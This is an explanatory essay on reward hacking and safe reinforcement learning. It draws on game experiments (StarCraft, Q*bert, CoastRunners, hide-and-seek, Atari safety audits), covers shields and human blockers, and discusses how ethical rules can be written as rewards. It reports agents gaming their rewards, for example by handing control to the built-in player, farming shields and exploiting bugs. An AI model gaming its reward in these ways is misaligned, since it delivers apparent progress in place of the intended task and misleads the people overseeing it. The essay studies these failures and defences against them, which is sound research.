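A second StarCraft exploit shows that agents can score well without playing as intended even when the reward matches the intended goal. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments that used no reward shaping. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over their units and fought competently. Because the reward rose during training, the researchers thought that the agents were learning to fight. The developers changed how the software handled the boundary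 so that the built-in player no longer took over.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the main problem in cases like these is the designers' false assumption about the world, rather than the bug itself. Designers often don't notice they have made such an assumption. Their example outside games is a system for directing traffic whose designers assume that the road network's own software has no security holes.

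### Exploits that appear late in training

Many of these exploits appeared only after an agent had been playing acceptably for some time. The StarCraft agents were winning almost every battle before they began to farm shields. The first Road Runner blocker kept deaths rare until 16 million frames into training. In Q\*bert, none of the three runs in the main comparison averaged more than 8,000 points after one hour, and the million-point bug appeared in the five-hour results. Baker and colleagues expected locking the ramps to be the last new strategy in hide-and-seek, but box surfing emerged after 380 million games.

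The absence of exploits early in training is therefore weak evidence that a score is safe to use. Krakovna and colleagues argue more broadly that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so designers have to specify tasks more carefully as algorithms improve. The game results fit this argument but do not test it directly, because they mostly compare the same algorithm after different amounts of training.

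Measuring the intended goal separately from the reward can sometimes reveal the change. In the 2021 StarCraft experiment, the reward alone would have looked like rapid progress, but the falling win rate showed that something had gone wrong. In Foerster's case, the reward already measured victory, and the researchers discovered the exploit only by watching the agents.

### Exploits and brilliant moves

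Surprise can't be what makes something an exploit, because AlphaGo's Move 37 was as surprising as anything in these examples and was a legitimate move. David Silver, who led work on the program, has explained that Go players learn to play a "shoulder hit" only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo played one on the fifth. The same general kind of search finds both such a move and a lagoon full of targets, by keeping whatever raises the reward.

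Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and reward hacking on a single spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate them. Where a solution falls depends on how well the specification captures what the designer wanted and on why someone is training the agent. They argue that exploiting a loophole is a good sign for a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given number. For example, Chrabaszcz and colleagues presented the Q\*bert bug as evidence that a simple method from the 1970s could reach unprecedented scores.

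Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six stages of increasingly sophisticated strategy, but later list it among the unwanted behaviours that better environments should prevent. It is an ingenious use of a tool in the simulator, but would be impossible in the physical world that the simulator is supposed to represent.

Human speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, deal with this ambiguity by agreeing on rules. Their communities often keep separate rankings for runs with and without glitches, so a trick that sets a record in one category can disqualify a run in another. In Suits's terms, each category is a different game. Many speedrunners use glitches to pass through walls or skip whole levels, and nobody thinks they have misunderstood the game. They know the intended route and choose to skip it, whereas the CoastRunners agent had no way to know that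 there was a race.

One test is whether the person who set the task would accept the result after seeing how the agent got it. Move 37 clearly passes, because the aim was to win at Go and the move broke no rule. So does a strategy that Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw in Breakout, where the player destroys a wall of bricks with a bouncing ball. The agent opened a hole at one side and sent the ball through it, which cleared bricks quickly. The boat's behaviour in the lagoon fails, because OpenAI wanted a boat that could race. Baiting the enemy in Q\*bert is harder to classify, because it would satisfy someone who wanted points but not someone who wanted completed levels.

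This test depends on a person's judgement, so Krakovna and colleagues are right that the line is not objective, in the sense that nobody can draw it from the agent's behaviour alone. It isn't arbitrary, though, because most of the cases in this section are easy to decide once somebody has said what the agent is for. Saying this in advance is difficult because designers often discover part of what they wanted only when an agent fails to provide it.

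### How common is reward hacking?

Collections of anecdotes cannot show how often reward hacking happens. Dharna and colleagues chose 26 accounts, representing the work of more than 100 researchers, for their surprising behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020 from existing lists and contributions. Neither collection records how many training runs produced nothing unusual, so a rate cannot be calculated. They also cannot show whether reward hacking is becoming more frequent, or which algorithms are most prone to it.

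Collections of exploits are likely to mislead in both directions about how common exploits are. Researchers probably retell the story of a boat on fire and forget the uneventful races, because the fire is more interesting. But an exploit enters a collection only if someone notices and reports it, and many researchers must have fixed a faulty reward without writing about it. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace" in modern AI. Their examples show that it occurs in many kinds of system, under both evolution and RL, but it could still be rare in each.

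A few experiments give small counts of how often agents use exploits. Of the three five-hour Q\*bert runs in the main comparison by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, only one has an average score high enough to suggest the million-point bug. The 2021 StarCraft paper reports that its algorithm mastered 13 of 14 battles, all but the one with the shield exploit. Each figure covers one algorithm on one set of tasks, and the researchers were not trying to measure how often exploits occur. A proper estimate would require choosing the games and defining an exploit in advance, training many agents, and inspecting all of them, including those with unremarkable scores.

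## Do high-scoring agents keep rules that the score ignores?

Giacobbe and Kroening ran a similar systematic check, but for broken rules instead of exploits. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari games (their paper gives both 30 and 31) and tested seven trained agents against every property. A *safety property* marks some moments in a game as unsafe, and an agent satisfies it by never reaching them.

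The agents had trained only for score and had no information about the rules, so the audit measured whether safe play comes as a side effect of playing well. There was some reason to expect this, because the researchers thought that keeping the rules would help an agent score, and many of the rules, such as not dying, are part of ordinary good play. The audit was therefore an easier test than "vegan" Pac-Man, where keeping the rule lowers the score.

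### The audit of 43 properties

To choose the agents, the researchers ranked 29 learning algorithms by the number of games in which each placed among the top five. They kept the highest-ranked ones for which trained agents were available and added DQN for comparison. Some of the seven agents use the same algorithm in different implementations.

Software had to recognise each breach. For some properties it could use the life count or changes in the score, but for others it had to read the screen. In the shooter Assault, for example, the player loses a life either by being hit or by firing too many shots in a short time, which overheats the gun. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to examine the pixels of the heat bar. They warn that this kind of detection took the most work and is the most prone to mistakes.

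The researchers did not use sticky actions, so a randomly repeated action can't explain a breach. To vary the games, they made the agent wait a different number of steps before playing each run, which gave 30 starting states. One run from each state was enough, because a repeat would have been identical. An agent satisfied a property only if all 30 runs were safe.

The properties vary greatly in difficulty. Giacobbe and Kroening call a property *shallow* if an agent can always avoid breaking it by acting differently at most ten frames earlier. Not overheating the gun in Assault is shallow, because the agent only has to stop firing just before the bar fills. They call a property *minimal* if an agent must satisfy it to reach even 10% of the human reference score. Hitting at least one pin in Bowling is minimal. It isn't shallow, because the agent makes the bad throw hundreds of frames before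 the ball misses. Other properties require nearly perfect play, including one that treats any failure to bowl a strike as unsafe.

Seven agents were tested on 43 properties, and the agent satisfied the property in only 72 of the 301 combinations (24%). Twenty-four properties were broken by every agent, and only four were satisfied by all seven, three of which were minimal. The agent trained with an algorithm called IQN had the most safe runs, but no algorithm reached 50% safe runs.

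The 24% figure depends heavily on which properties the researchers chose, and it would have been higher if they had included fewer rules like the one about strikes. The result for overheating is more informative. All seven agents broke this rule, although it is easy to keep and an agent that breaks it loses a life. Some agents never died in other games, which a person would probably find harder than avoiding overheating.

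In most combinations, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. The paper also concludes that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time. These findings are compatible if "most of the time" refers to moments within a game, because a single breach makes the whole run unsafe. An agent could behave well for thousands of frames in every game and still fail all 30 runs.

### Why a strong correlation is not enough

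The audit also found a correlation of 0.69 between an agent's reward and its share of safe runs. Better players were generally safer, but they still broke most of the rules. Both can be true because a correlation measures whether two quantities rise together, not how high they are. If three agents score 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 points and play safely in 10%, 20% and 30% of their games, the correlation is 1, but even the best agent breaks the rule in 70% of its games.

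A second reason is that training optimises for a high average return, while a safety guarantee requires that no run ever enters an unsafe state. The average can favour a policy that breaks the rule. For example, suppose a careful agent scores 1,000 points in every game, while a careless one takes a risky shortcut that adds 10 points. In one game out of 30, the shortcut leads to a breach that loses 100 points. The careless agent still averages about 1,007 points, so training would select it, even if the breach should never happen.

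Giacobbe and Kroening mention another possible explanation: the agents hadn't trained for long enough. In individual runs, agents handled complicated dangers correctly and then failed in simple situations, which suggests that they were capable of safe play but unreliable. The audit can't separate the two explanations because it tested finished agents and didn't train any of them for longer.

### Simulating a few steps ahead

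The researchers then tried to repair the agents without retraining them. They added a *shield*, a mechanism that blocks actions leading to a forbidden state. Theirs uses the game's emulator to look a fixed number of steps ahead, written *H*. Before each move, it works as follows:

1. Take the agent's preferred action and simulate the next *H* steps, with the agent continuing to play as usual. If nothing unsafe happens, allow the action.
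2. If something unsafe does happen, return to the saved state and search through other sequences of actions.
3. Choose the action that the agent ranks highest among those that begin at least one safe sequence of *H* steps.
4. If there is no safe sequence, let the agent's original choice stand.

In Freeway, for instance, the shield lets the agent move up or down while the road is clear, but blocks "up" when a car is about to pass directly above. It is called a *bounded-prescience shield* because it predicts the future exactly, but only up to a limit.

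That limit matters because the search can grow exponentially. With *n* possible actions at each step, there are up to *n*<sup>*H*</sup> sequences to check. If all 18 joystick actions are available, five steps give about 1.9 million sequences and ten give about 3.6 trillion. The shield usually checks far fewer, since it searches only when the agent's own plan is unsafe and stops as soon as it finds a safe sequence. Even so, it cannot realistically look hundreds of frames ahead, as it would need to in Bowling.

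The researchers tested the shield on the DQN and IQN agents with a limit of five steps. Both agents then satisfied all the shallow properties, including the one about overheating. The shield also repaired some harder properties that the agents had already kept in most runs. However, 26 of the 43 properties for DQN and 21 for IQN were unsafe in every run, with or without the shield. The paper's claim to have improved "the overall safety of all agents across all games" is therefore too strong.

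The shielded agents scored only slightly more than the unshielded ones. The researchers reasonably suggest that training had not removed the breaches because avoiding them earns an agent few extra points.

This shield needs a perfect copy of the world that it can rewind, which is hard to find outside games. It also looks only a few steps ahead, so it can allow an action that is safe for five steps but makes a breach unavoidable on the sixth.

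### Shields that learn how the game works

An agent doesn't need a perfect simulator if it can learn a model of the game and test its actions in that model. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) built a shield that works this way in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*. They reused the audit's labels of unsafe states. Someone still has to supply those labels, but the shield learns everything else from play.

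The system trains two policies, one to earn points and a backup only to avoid breaking rules. Before each move, it simulates 512 possible futures in which the points-seeking policy stays in control. Each future runs for 15 steps, and a separate network estimates the danger beyond that, extending the forecast to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play. If fewer than 99% of the futures look safe, meaning at least six look unsafe, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

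Unlike the earlier shield, this one is fast enough to use during training. In its first test, with one training run per game, it reduced breaches by 27% in Assault and 69% in the submarine game Seaquest. The best score rose in Assault and fell by more than a third in Seaquest.

Later that year, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a newer version on five games. They compared it with the same learning system without protection, and with a version that penalised breaches and adjusted the size of the penalty automatically. The table gives the total number of breaches over 40 million frames of training.

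| Game | What the rule forbids | No protection | Penalty | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Being hit, overheating | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | Leaving the court, shooting before clearing the ball | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | Crashing the car | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | Losing energy or a life | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | Surfacing without a diver, being hit, running out of oxygen | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

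The shield reduced breaches in every game, by between 21% in Enduro and 97% in Kung-Fu Master. The penalty was much less dependable and increased breaches in two games. The shielded agents' best scores were about as high as the unshielded agents', or higher. Goodall and Belardinelli think this is probably because following the rules mostly also earned points, which they note won't always be the case.

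These results come from one training run per game, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Thousands of breaches also remained. In Enduro, an unshielded agent using an older algorithm, Rainbow, crashed 108,000 times, fewer than the shielded agent. Because the shield has to learn how the game works, it offers little protection early in training, when an agent makes many of its mistakes.

The paper proves a mathematical guarantee, but it applies only if the learned model is very accurate. With the settings used for Atari, the guarantee requires the model's predicted probabilities for the next state to be within 0.3 percentage points of the true ones. The paper calls this assumption "quite strong" and does not show that it held in any of the games.

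### Shielding in 2025 and 2026

A shield can also fail because the world changes. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and must stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. A shield can enforce both rules as long as high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

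Their system watches for events that contradict the shield's assumptions. When it finds one, it pauses the agent, revises the assumptions and builds a new shield. If the original rules have become impossible to keep, it weakens them as little as it can and records the change in a form that people can read. In tests on the mine pump and Seaquest, agents with this shield complied perfectly and earned nearly the highest possible reward. But once the rules have been weakened, perfect compliance shows only that the agent kept the weaker rules, and a person would still need to judge whether those are acceptable.

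*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tests two rules in Seaquest that depend on the past. Under Rule A, the submarine may surface only with a diver on board, must not run out of oxygen and must not be hit. Rule B requires it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. One screen doesn't show how long the diver has been on board, so a small program counts the steps.

The 2023 shields estimated what would happen if the points-seeking policy kept playing. The new shield instead checks whether the backup policy could still keep the agent safe after the proposed action. This should lead to fewer unnecessary interventions, because an action can be acceptable even if the backup policy would have to take over afterwards.

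The results below are averages over five training runs, with breaches given per 10,000 steps.

| Method | Return, Rule A | Breaches, Rule A | Return, Rule B | Breaches, Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| Adjustable penalty | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| 2023 shield | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| New shield | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

Rule A closely matches good play, so the unprotected agent rarely broke it, and the shields made only a small difference. Rule B is much closer to a rule that the score ignores. The unprotected agent broke it over three times as often as Rule A, and both shields cut these breaches by more than 85% without lowering the return. The penalty reduced breaches of Rule B just as much, but it also cut the agent's return by three-quarters, and it nearly doubled breaches of Rule A. The two shields had similar breach rates,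 and the new shield's higher return under Rule B is well within the variation between runs.

Goodall and Belardinelli also prove stronger guarantees than before, but these don't cover the Seaquest experiments. The proof requires that the risks allowed at each step add up to no more than the risk allowed for the whole game. In Seaquest, the shield accepted a 1% risk at every step, and a game could last 27,000 steps.

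The guarantees are more useful in small environments. In a miniature Pac-Man game, an ordinary Q-learning agent earned a nearly perfect return but kept the safety rule in only 40% of games. Given a complete model of the game, the new shield raised this to 99.7% without lowering the return. When the shield had to learn from experience, one version kept the rule in 89% of games, short of the 99% target, and another reached 98% but earned almost no return.

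*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a gridworld where the agent can slip into lava. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. Shields calculated from a full model of the gridworld prevented nearly all the falls, and the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training.

### A person who blocks bad moves

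All these shields need a rule that software can check. Saunders and colleagues, whose Road Runner agent learned to die on purpose, instead had a person block any move that seemed about to cause a "catastrophe". They used the word for an outcome the agent must never cause, even at the start of training.

The researchers chose one outcome in each of three games as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the normal game. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was dying on Level 1. Like the shallow properties in the audit, these outcomes can all be prevented by changing the action at the last moment, so the person didn't need to be good at the game.

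The researchers used the Road Runner procedure in all three games. Two of them first oversaw the agent for 4.5 hours, watching every frame with the game slowed down. Whenever they blocked a move, a safe action replaced it and the agent received a penalty. A neural network, the *blocker*, then took over and supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set it to be overcautious because missing one catastrophe was worse than blocking some harmless moves.

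Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, an early blocker failed, but a corrected one reduced the death rate to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

That is impressive, but still far from the goal of no catastrophes. If each frame carries an independent 0.0001 chance of death, an agent has a 63% chance of dying within 10,000 frames.

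The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with. Saunders and colleagues tried it on several, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and the agents still mastered the game. This is a good result for a very simple rule. The blocker only needs to recognise where the paddle is and which way it is about to move.

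### Why penalties alone failed in Pong

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received penalties but were free to make the forbidden moves once the human phase had ended. Such an agent has to cause some catastrophes before it can learn that they are bad, but it could in principle stop after a few. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole game, so it could never gain by breaking the rule. The agents mostly learned to avoid catastrophes, but they never stopped causing them completely.

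In Pong, the researchers traced this to *catastrophic forgetting* (unrelated to the catastrophes in the game), in which a neural network loses what it has learned as it learns other things. The network stores everything it learns in the same weights. Once an agent avoids the bottom of the screen, it stops receiving penalties there, but training keeps changing the weights as other parts of its play improve. Those changes can gradually erase what it learned about the forbidden move, so the agent tries the move again and has to relearn to avoid it.

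To test this explanation, the researchers counted how often an agent that had mastered Pong under the blocker attempted a catastrophe. The agent might instead have been picking bad actions by chance, because it chose its actions partly at random, so they switched off the randomness, further learning, or both.

| Attempted catastrophes per game | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
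| Some randomness in its actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| No randomness | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning increased the rate of attempted forbidden moves. Switching off learning reduced the attempts, and switching off both learning and randomness eliminated them. This is strong evidence for forgetting, at least in Pong. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and 30%.

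A long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep behaving well while it is still learning, because it may be losing the knowledge that produced the record. The blocker avoids this problem because it stops learning before it takes over. The necessary size of the penalty is a separate question, and a larger penalty would not have solved the problem in Pong.

### The cost of human oversight

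Saunders and colleagues estimated how much human time their method would need in other settings. The total time, *C*, is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time a person needs to check one observation, *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of examples of catastrophes that the blocker needs, and ρ (rho) is the number of observations the person must check to find one such example. In Pong, each check took 0.8 seconds, the blocker needed 120 examples, and one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe:

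0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

This was feasible only because a new agent makes many mistakes. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. Training a blocker for the remaining mistakes therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer.

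Games where the danger comes later would also take much longer to oversee. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of ledges, and an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all. The researchers estimate that watching for falls would take a person at least a year. At the Pong overseer's speed, it would take two and a half years without a break.

They suggest several ways to reduce the time, such as having agents deliberately seek out catastrophes early in training so that the blocker gets its examples sooner. A system could also call the person only when the agent approaches something dangerous or unfamiliar. But to prevent every catastrophe, that system would have to recognise every new danger in time to block the move or call for help.

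## Can an ethical rule be expressed as points?

Penalties failed in Pong because the agent forgot what it had learned, but even an agent that forgets nothing can break a rule if breaking it earns more points than the penalty takes away. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses a Pac-Man maze small enough to show when that happens.

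The maze holds 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. The agent can eat both ghosts after each power pellet, so up to four in a game. The points are the same as in the maze of Noothigattu and colleagues: 10 for a food pellet, 200 for a ghost and 500 for winning, with 1 lost per step and 500 for being caught. The highest possible score is therefore

55 × 10 + 500 + 4 × 200 − 55 = 1,795

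where the last 55 is one step for each pellet. An agent that eats no ghosts gives up 800 of these points and can score at most about 995. (A real game takes more steps, so both figures are slightly generous.)

Suppose a researcher wants a "vegan" agent and subtracts 150 points for each ghost eaten. Each ghost still adds 50 points, so the best policy is to eat all four, for a total of 1,195. At a penalty of exactly 200, eating a ghost in itself leaves the score unchanged, and above 200 it lowers the score.

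A penalty of 201 points may still be too small, because eating a ghost can also help the agent win. Winning is worth 1,000 points more than being caught, even without counting the uneaten pellets. With a penalty of 300, the agent loses a net 100 points for eating a ghost, but its expected score still rises if doing so increases its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Eating a ghost that blocks a corridor and is about to become dangerous again might well increase the chance that much.

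Delay can also shrink a penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 500 that arrives 100 steps after the act counts for only 183. The vegan rule avoids this problem, since the agent can lose the points as it eats the ghost. But Neufeld and colleagues also use a rule that a "hungry" Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The penalty for breaking it comes when the score reaches 100, perhaps long after the agent turned away from its last good opportunity.

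Researchers also can't just choose an enormous penalty. When Neufeld and colleagues imposed the hungry and vegan rules together, too large a penalty for eating ghosts could make the agent break the hungry rule more often. For the vegan rule alone, they tried 100 penalties between 50 and 5,000 and chose 1,637, about eight times the value of a ghost. The agent may not have needed a penalty that large, because they were looking for a good balance between score and rule-keeping rather than the smallest penalty that would work.

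### Penalties, limits and priorities

Subtracting points is only one way to combine a rule with a reward. Researchers usually describe the alternatives with a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an RL task. An MDP consists of the states, the actions, the reward and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Let *J<sub>R</sub>*(π) be the average return of a policy π under the original reward, and *J<sub>C</sub>*(π) its average number of breaches per game.

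With a **weighted penalty**, the agent maximises a single total in which each breach costs λ (lambda) points:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$$

With a **constraint**, the agent maximises reward among the policies whose average number of breaches stays within a limit *d*. The model is then a *constrained* MDP:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

With a **strict priority order**, the rule always comes first. The agent considers only the policies with the fewest breaches, and uses reward to choose among those:

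$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\min}} J_R(\pi), \quad \text{where } \Pi_{\min} \text{ contains the policies with the smallest } J_C$$

Researchers call this order *lexicographic*, because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

Strict priority can stop an agent from doing its task, even though it seems the natural choice for a serious moral rule. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose most important rule is to avoid collisions. Any journey carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so a car that follows the priority order strictly will never leave the garage, however safely it could drive.

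Some invented numbers make the comparison easier. Suppose the car has three policies, and the value of a day's journeys counts as its reward.

| Policy | Value per day | Collisions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garage | 0 | 0 |
| Drive carefully | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Drive recklessly | 110 | 0.01 |

Strict priority keeps the car in the garage. A weighted penalty selects careful driving if λ is between about 1,010 and 1,000,000, reckless driving if λ is lower, and staying in the garage if it is higher. A limit of 0.001 collisions per day also selects careful driving if the car must stick to one policy.

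However, if the car may choose at random each morning how to drive, it can do better under the same limit by driving recklessly on an average of one day in 11. It then averages exactly 0.001 collisions, and its average value rises to 100.9. The limit works as an allowance, and maximising reward favours using all of it. This may be acceptable for fuel or noise, but most people who set a limit on collisions would not want the car to speed whenever it was below that limit.

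The garage problem can also arise in Pac-Man. Ghosts wander at random, so an agent that has eaten a power pellet might bump into an edible ghost by accident. If the agent can clear the maze without eating a power pellet, strict priority for the vegan rule requires it to avoid every pellet of that kind, even when eating one would save it from being caught.

Neufeld and colleagues soften the order instead. They rate each trained agent with a formula in which higher-ranked rules count for more, but not infinitely more:

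$$\zeta = \frac{\text{score}}{\text{highest possible score}} + \sum_i b^{k_i} f_i$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the agent never breaks rule *i* and falls towards 0 as breaches increase, and *k<sub>i</sub>* is the rule's rank. With *b* set to 10, full compliance with a rule of rank 1 counts ten times as much as a perfect score, and full compliance with a rule of rank 2 counts a hundred times as much. A large improvement on a minor rule can then outweigh a tiny lapse on a major one. As *b* grows, the ratings approach strict priority and the garage problem returns. Someone still has to choose *b*, which is a moral judgement about how much one rule may give way to another.

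### Finding a weight that is large enough

Manel Rodríguez Soto and colleagues have tried to replace guesswork about penalties with a calculation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023), Rodríguez Soto describes two steps. A designer first turns a moral value into an ethical reward, *R<sub>e</sub>*, that is separate from the agent's own reward, *R*<sub>0</sub>. The second step, *ethical embedding*, merges them into one:

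$$R = R_0 + w R_e$$

The aim is a weight *w* that makes ethical behaviour the agent's best option. Let π\* be the policy with the highest ethical return and, among policies equal in that respect, the highest return of its own. If *V*<sub>0</sub> and *V<sub>e</sub>* stand for a policy's two returns, π\* beats a less ethical policy π when

$$w > \frac{V_0(\pi) - V_0(\pi^*)}{V_e(\pi^*) - V_e(\pi)}$$

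The right-hand side is the number of points given up for each breach avoided. The weight has to exceed the largest such number among all the alternatives.

If an agent eats ghosts just for the points, a penalty of 200 points per ghost cancels the gain. Suppose another policy uses power pellets for protection, averages 20 points more than the best vegan policy, and accidentally eats a ghost in one game out of 100. Cancelling its advantage takes a penalty of 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 points per ghost. Preventing rare accidents can therefore require a much larger penalty than deterring an agent from eating ghosts on purpose.

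To find exactly how large the ethical weight must be, the designer needs the returns of every policy that is best for some weight, a set called the *convex hull*. Computing this set is feasible only in small environments. Neufeld and colleagues report that earlier work with a similar method needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory to find weights for two rules in a fairly small environment. The guarantee also assumes that agents observe the full state and that their training reaches the best policy. Above all, it covers only the ethical reward as the designer wrote it, so if *R<sub>e</sub>* leaves out something that matters morally, the guaranteed weight won't make the agent take it into account.

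Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues drop the strict assumptions in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* and search for a weight by trial. They begin by training agents that always put the ethical reward first, to see how ethical the behaviour can get. They then train new agents with a weight at the midpoint of a range. If those agents come close enough to the ethical standard, the researchers try a smaller weight, and if not, a larger one.

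Their test is a game in which five agents gather apples, and each needs 40 to survive. Some agents are bad at gathering and depend on a shared donation box. An agent that donates an apple loses 1 point of its own reward and, if it already has enough to survive, gains 0.7 points of ethical reward. On its own, such a donation therefore raises the donor's total reward once *w* exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The search, which has to account for everything else that happens in the game, found a *w* of 2.5 when efficient gatherers were a minority and about 1.72 when they were a majority.

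All five agents survived in 100% and 98% of games with these weights, compared with 10% and 66% when the ethical reward had a weight of zero. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' own returns and added very little ethical return. The method is much more practical than the exact one, but it replaces a proof with a test of trained agents. The researchers also assume that some weight is large enough.

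### Rules that no Markov reward can express

The usual kind of reward in RL, called a *Markov* reward, depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on anything earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to say what an agent should do: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of whole sequences of play. For each, it proves that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works.

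One of their examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, although any of the four directions will do. If the state is just the agent's position, no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all others. Whether moving left is right in one square depends on what the agent does in the other squares, and a Markov reward can't take those other moves into account.

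An invented fairness rule for Pac-Man shows why such rewards fail. Suppose Pac-Man always meets an edible blue ghost and then an edible orange one, and must either eat both or spare both. The state does not record whether Pac-Man ate the blue ghost. Let *x* be the total reward for eating the blue ghost and *y* the total for eating the orange one, with 0 for sparing either.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
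|---|---|---|
| Spare both | Yes | 0 |
| Eat both | Yes | *x* + *y* |
| Eat only the blue ghost | No | *x* |
| Eat only the orange ghost | No | *y* |

For sparing both to score higher than eating only one, *x* and *y* must both be negative. But then eating both scores lower than eating only one, so no choice of *x* and *y* makes both acceptable policies score higher than eating only one.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. But random sets are probably a poor guide to the rules people care about. The vegan rule doesn't have this problem, because each breach is visible when it happens and can be penalised separately.

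The same paper presents an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists in a given environment and produces one if it does. However, a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments and still have no single reward that works in both. A researcher who wants an agent to keep one rule across many mazes could therefore find that no single reward works in all of them, even if each maze has a suitable reward of its own.

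### Giving the agent a memory

The fairness rule becomes easy to express if the state records whether Pac-Man ate the blue ghost. The reward can then include a penalty for treating the orange ghost differently. This reward is still Markov, because the state now includes the relevant part of the past.

Neufeld and colleagues use this idea for the hungry rule. A small program called an automaton tracks whether the agent has eaten a ghost and whether its score has reached 100. The agent receives the automaton's state along with the usual information about the maze, and loses points when the automaton detects a breach of the rule.

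Each rule that requires memory multiplies the number of possible states. Ten rules that each need one yes-or-no record can make the state space 1,024 times as large. Neural networks handle this better than tables because they can generalise between similar states. But someone also has to know in advance which parts of the past matter, and that may be difficult for a rule such as "keep your promises".

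Another option is to keep several totals instead of one. For the fairness rule, one total could go up by 1 when Pac-Man eats the blue ghost and down by 1 when he eats the orange one, while a second total does the opposite. If neither may end below zero, Pac-Man has to eat each ghost equally often. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves more generally that some collection of Markov rewards can always characterise a given set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that never choose at random. The paper gives no algorithm for checking its conditions.

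### The defence of the reward hypothesis

These examples bear on an old claim in RL, the *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton formulated. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reply to Abel and colleagues by working out exactly what a goal has to be like for the claim to be true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history happens. Under their assumptions, a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

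- **Completeness.** For any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** A preference for A over B stays the same if both are mixed with an equal chance of some third outcome.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them by a discount factor, but may not change it in any other way.

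The first four conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice and are enough to allow a reward that depends on the entire history. The fifth lets the reward depend on the latest step alone. The fairness rule violates this fifth condition, because eating the orange ghost is better if the blue one has been eaten and worse if it has been spared. Bowling and colleagues trace one of Abel's main counterexamples to the same condition and note that a richer state resolves it.

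In another of Abel's counterexamples, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases because they count policies that always produce the same history as equally good. That seems right for judging results, but someone who cares about an agent's dispositions might disagree, since a guard who would accept a bribe but is never offered one produces the same history as an honest guard.

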